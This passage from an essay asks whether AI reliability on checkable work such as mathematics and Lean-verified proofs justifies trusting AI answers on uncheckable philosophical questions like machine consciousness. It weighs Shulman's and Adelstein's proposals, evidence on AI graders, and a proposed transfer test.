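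Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches without success. Many specialists had come to regard a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, on evidence that seemed good, until a proof showed they were wrong. Philosophers often trust a theory for a similar reason, because nobody has found a convincing objection to it, but they have no equivalent of Lean for detecting their mistakes.

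The record is growing quickly. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 337 results on open mathematical problems, which took an average of about three hours of computing each. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found the writing so bad that she thought nobody could read it without an AI's help. This is a smaller problem in mathematics than elsewhere, because Lean can check a proof once someone has translated it into Lean's language, however unreadable the original was.

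### How much a record can show

Suppose an AI answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions of some kind without a mistake. If it typically got one question in a thousand wrong, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). So people could be fairly confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand. But this applies only to further questions of the same kind. The managers could learn a lot about the next proof from three million correct ones, but nothing about their conversational program unless they had some reason to think that the two questions call for the same abilities.

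The table shows how much depends on that reason, assuming that the AI is as accurate on uncheckable yes-or-no questions as on checkable ones if success carries over, and right only half the time if it doesn't.

| Chance that success carries over | Confidence if the AI is right about 95% of checkable questions | Confidence if it is right about 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 60% |
| 50% | 73% | 75% |
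| 80% | 86% | 90% |

Making a fiftieth as many mistakes on checkable questions raises confidence in an AI's answers to uncheckable ones by at most four points. Evidence that success carries over from one kind of question to the other raises it much more. So if someone already knows that AI is very good at mathematics, hearing that it has proved another theorem should add little to their confidence.

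### Shulman's proposal

Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, describes several ways of getting AIs to do philosophy well, and thinks the most promising is arguably one that the researcher Carl Shulman devised. Developers would train superintelligent AIs that form their beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general theories even when they fit the data less neatly. The AIs could also differ in how they use evidence about testable matters to draw conclusions about untestable ones.

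People would then compare the AIs on checkable questions in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting. They would put philosophical questions to the AIs that did best, and trust their answers.

The proposal assumes that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions also work best for uncheckable ones. Adelstein acknowledges that this may be false. Perhaps success in science comes mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. If so, a preference for simplicity might lead the winning AI to side with Dunn, whose theory covers brains and machines with a single rule. Physicists have good reason to prefer simple theories, because many such theories have passed severe tests, but nobody knows whether simple theories of consciousness tend to be true.

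The comparison could also miss what matters most. Adelstein says that reaching the right moral view may take the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning. Suppose two of Shulman's AIs reason identically, but one starts from the intuition that animal pain matters as much as human pain and the other that it matters much less. They would prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts. However many checkable questions we added, they would still tie for first place while disagreeing about factory farming.

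Adelstein suggests that training for superintelligence might produce accurate intuitions anyway, because it would remove common biases. People could also combine the views of several of the best AIs, so that one AI's peculiarities did less harm. But this would not correct a mistake they had all learned from the same human writing.

Adelstein says that if Shulman's proposal fails, it is hard to see how anyone could be assured that AIs had found the right answers. Dai could agree and conclude that nobody should be assured of that.

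### A ladder of graders

Adelstein's other main proposal doesn't need checkable questions. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they do philosophy, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. If people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, the result should be AIs somewhat better than most philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after, and so on. The graders would judge how good the reasoning is and try not to reward agreement with their own views, though an absurd enough conclusion, such as that the earth is flat, would count against an AI.

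The ladder works only if graders at every level can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Adelstein thinks this ability is common in other fields and would be surprised if it suddenly failed. It might fail, though, because judging an answer is sometimes as hard as finding it. To be sure that a chess move is the best, a player has to consider the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies, and so on, which is about as much work as finding the best move. Judging whether a philosophical argument survives every possible objection could be like this.

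Mistakes could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of picking out the better philosophers among its successors, the chance that ten generations would all do so would be about 60%. Later graders might correct earlier mistakes, but they are less likely to correct mistakes they share. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own.

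Other recent evidence on AI graders is discouraging. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In one test, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tended to overrate solutions from systems at or above their own level. The ladder would rely on graders to judge such systems. Fin Moorhouse, interviewing Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

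The human graders on the bottom rung may also have trouble. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years and had them assess philosophical answers without knowing who wrote them. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. Developers who trained a model on these scholars' grades would need to know whether the scholars had noticed something that AI really lacked or had raised their standards to keep AI out.

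Even perfect graders might reward skill that doesn't lead to the truth, if the ideal Kantian is as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. Adelstein accepts that this is possible but thinks it far from obvious. Someone who knows enough biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and perhaps someone who is good enough at philosophy can see that a moral theory is true. But biologists came to accept evolution through evidence as well as better reasoning. Fossils, and later genes, could have contradicted the theory.

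### Why success might carry over

One reply to Dai is that philosophy requires much the same abilities as science. It draws on the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that, like mathematics, philosophy is a science but not a natural science. On this view, philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may have more in common with philosophy than with experimental physics. If that is right, an AI that can do theoretical physics already has much of what it needs to do philosophy.

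Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the question is whether the methods that automate mathematics and physics will also automate philosophy, and that calling philosophy a science doesn't answer that question. Philosophers don't get the fairly definite feedback that physicists and mathematicians get on their work.

Carlsmith gives a more specific reason for optimism, which is that philosophers rely on many skills that people can test in other fields. These include logic, the close analysis that lawyers practise, and the humility of good forecasters, whose predictions come true about as often as they expect. He suggests that a lot of philosophy may just be clear thinking about concepts, plus logic, attention to the evidence, and rules of thumb, such as preferring simple theories, from fields with objectively correct answers. If so, training AIs in those fields should help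 them with philosophy.

Philosophers have taken a lesson that gamblers can learn from experience and used it to argue that anyone's degrees of belief, on any subject, should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If they buy both, they will spend $1.20 and get back $1, losing 20 cents whatever the weather.

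This is a success for transfer, but the managers learn from it only that their confidence that the program is conscious and their confidence that it isn't should add up to 100%, not how to divide the 100% between the two. Adelstein raises the same difficulty when he considers whether superintelligent AIs would be good at philosophy by default. Reasoning might make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting the assumptions it began with.

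Proof software has a similar limit. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents Pensatura, a prototype AI system for philosophy. It breaks an answer into arguments, states each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, and uses the proof software Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about the managers' program follows from Dunn's theory, but not that the theory is true. In Mintz-Woo's terms, such a system could become an excellent weak expert, and have a record that shows it, without being a strong expert.

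### Why it might not

Dai thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence, considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can carry it out fully, but it roughly describes what good empirical reasoning aims at. Nobody has anything comparable for philosophy, and the two subjects' methods look quite different, so Dai would find it suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well in both.

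Defenders could answer that people used logic and arithmetic successfully for centuries before anyone had a satisfactory theory of them. But those people could tell when they had gone wrong, as a merchant can when the accounts don't balance. As Carlsmith says, we get no such feedback in ethics. An AI that came to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at its tasks, while one with a mistaken view of what makes a life go well could keep succeeding at everything people measured. Researchers can observe how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but these observations don't show whether the agreed answer is right.

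Human experts often overestimate how far their abilities extend. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment on questions outside their field. Linus Pauling, for example, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and went on to promote large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Later trials of vitamin C pills found no benefit. Someone who judged Pauling by his record in chemistry would have trusted him about vitamin C, and he may have trusted himself for the same reason.

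The comparison with trespassers is partly unfair to AI. A chemist who gives opinions on medicine may not have read the medical research, but the leading models have learned from an enormous amount of philosophical writing. Zhu and Lazar found that the models could list most of the considerations that professional philosophers thought relevant to a moral dilemma. So an AI that answers a question about consciousness isn't ignorant of the field. The remaining worry is that people will trust its philosophy as much as they can justifiably trust its mathematics.

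Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule that would guard against this. Users should normally defer to an AI that has proved more reliable than they are, but should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
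- The user has relevant reasons that the AI probably didn't consider.

Lange also warns that an AI's general success may lead people to think it is infallible and has already taken their reasons into account.

Consciousness seems to lie outside any validated domain, so under Lange's rule the managers should not simply defer. The rule leaves open how widely to draw a domain, so a defender could object that the relevant one is difficult reasoning in general, which includes philosophy. But the defender would then be assuming that success in mathematics carries over to philosophy, which is what they set out to show.

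### Would anyone trust a mathematician on ethics?

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell did as much as anyone to create modern logic. In 1902 Russell found a contradiction in Frege's system, and Frege saw at once that it was serious. They had no comparable way to settle moral questions. Russell went to prison in 1918 over an article he wrote against the First World War, and Frege's 1924 diary is openly antisemitic. Someone who ranked thinkers by their logic, as Shulman proposes to rank AIs, would have put both near the top but learned little about which to follow on politics.

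Two people are too few to show that logical and moral ability are unrelated. Mathematicians may on average be a little better than other people at spotting inconsistencies in a moral view. Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophy students reason better, which suggests that some reasoning skills go together with studying ethics. Still, hardly anyone would adopt a mathematician's view of abortion because the mathematician had proved a theorem, and it would probably make no difference if the mathematician were also a first-rate chemist and an excellent forecaster.

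Defenders of AI can argue that a superintelligent AI would have a broader record than any human has ever had, and breadth does help. If an AI kept succeeding in unrelated fields it had not trained for, that would be better evidence of general ability than any number of theorems. The managers could then reasonably give its opinion more weight than a mathematician's. But the record would cover only fields where somebody could check the answers, and Frege and Russell disagreed about a question that nobody could check.

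### Evidence from open-ended work

If success carried over easily, AIs that had become much better at checkable tasks should also have become much better at tasks that call for judgment. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan saw a "growing chasm" between AI performance on the two kinds of task. They test AI agents on long, messy assignments, including AI research with no set answer. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the leading agents' papers.

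METR found the same pattern. Its main measure of progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. On its original set of tasks, this length had been doubling every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. During training, developers can automatically reward correct solutions in coding and mathematics, but not a good choice of research topic.

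An AI's success doesn't always carry over, even from tests to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on test results with AI companies' data on their own research. The test-based estimates of how long a task an AI could complete with 80% reliability were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, but people can still tell whether it succeeded, so going from tests to work is a much smaller step than going from mathematics to questions about consciousness.

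These results count against the assumption that transfer happens by itself, but they don't rule it out. The gap can widen even while models improve at both kinds of task, if they improve faster at one. The results also don't show what training on checkable tasks contributes to judgment. To find out, researchers could train only one of two copies of a model further in mathematics and coding, then have experts compare the copies' open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

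The abilities of current models also don't limit what later ones can do. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects that AI systems will eventually drive a significant portion of philosophical research, though he acknowledges that many of the AI-generated papers journals now receive are of doubtful quality. If he is right, AI will become more useful to philosophers, but that won't show that its conclusions are true.

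### A possible test

Some philosophical questions have become checkable. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which just by looking if they gained sight. Philosophers argued about it for more than three centuries. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported that a few children in India who had just gained sight through surgery could not at first recognise by sight objects they had only felt.

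Researchers could use questions like this to test transfer. They could train several models only on writing from before the answers were known, then check whether the models that were best at mathematics and forecasting also did best on the old philosophical questions. If they did, the managers would have a reason to use a lower row of the table, where the chance of success carrying over is higher. It would be difficult to find enough questions and to keep every trace of the answers out of the training data.

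The questions would also be an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones that an experiment could eventually answer. Held and colleagues could ask the children what they saw and compare their answers with the objects on the table. If the managers ask their program what it feels, they have nothing to compare its answer with.
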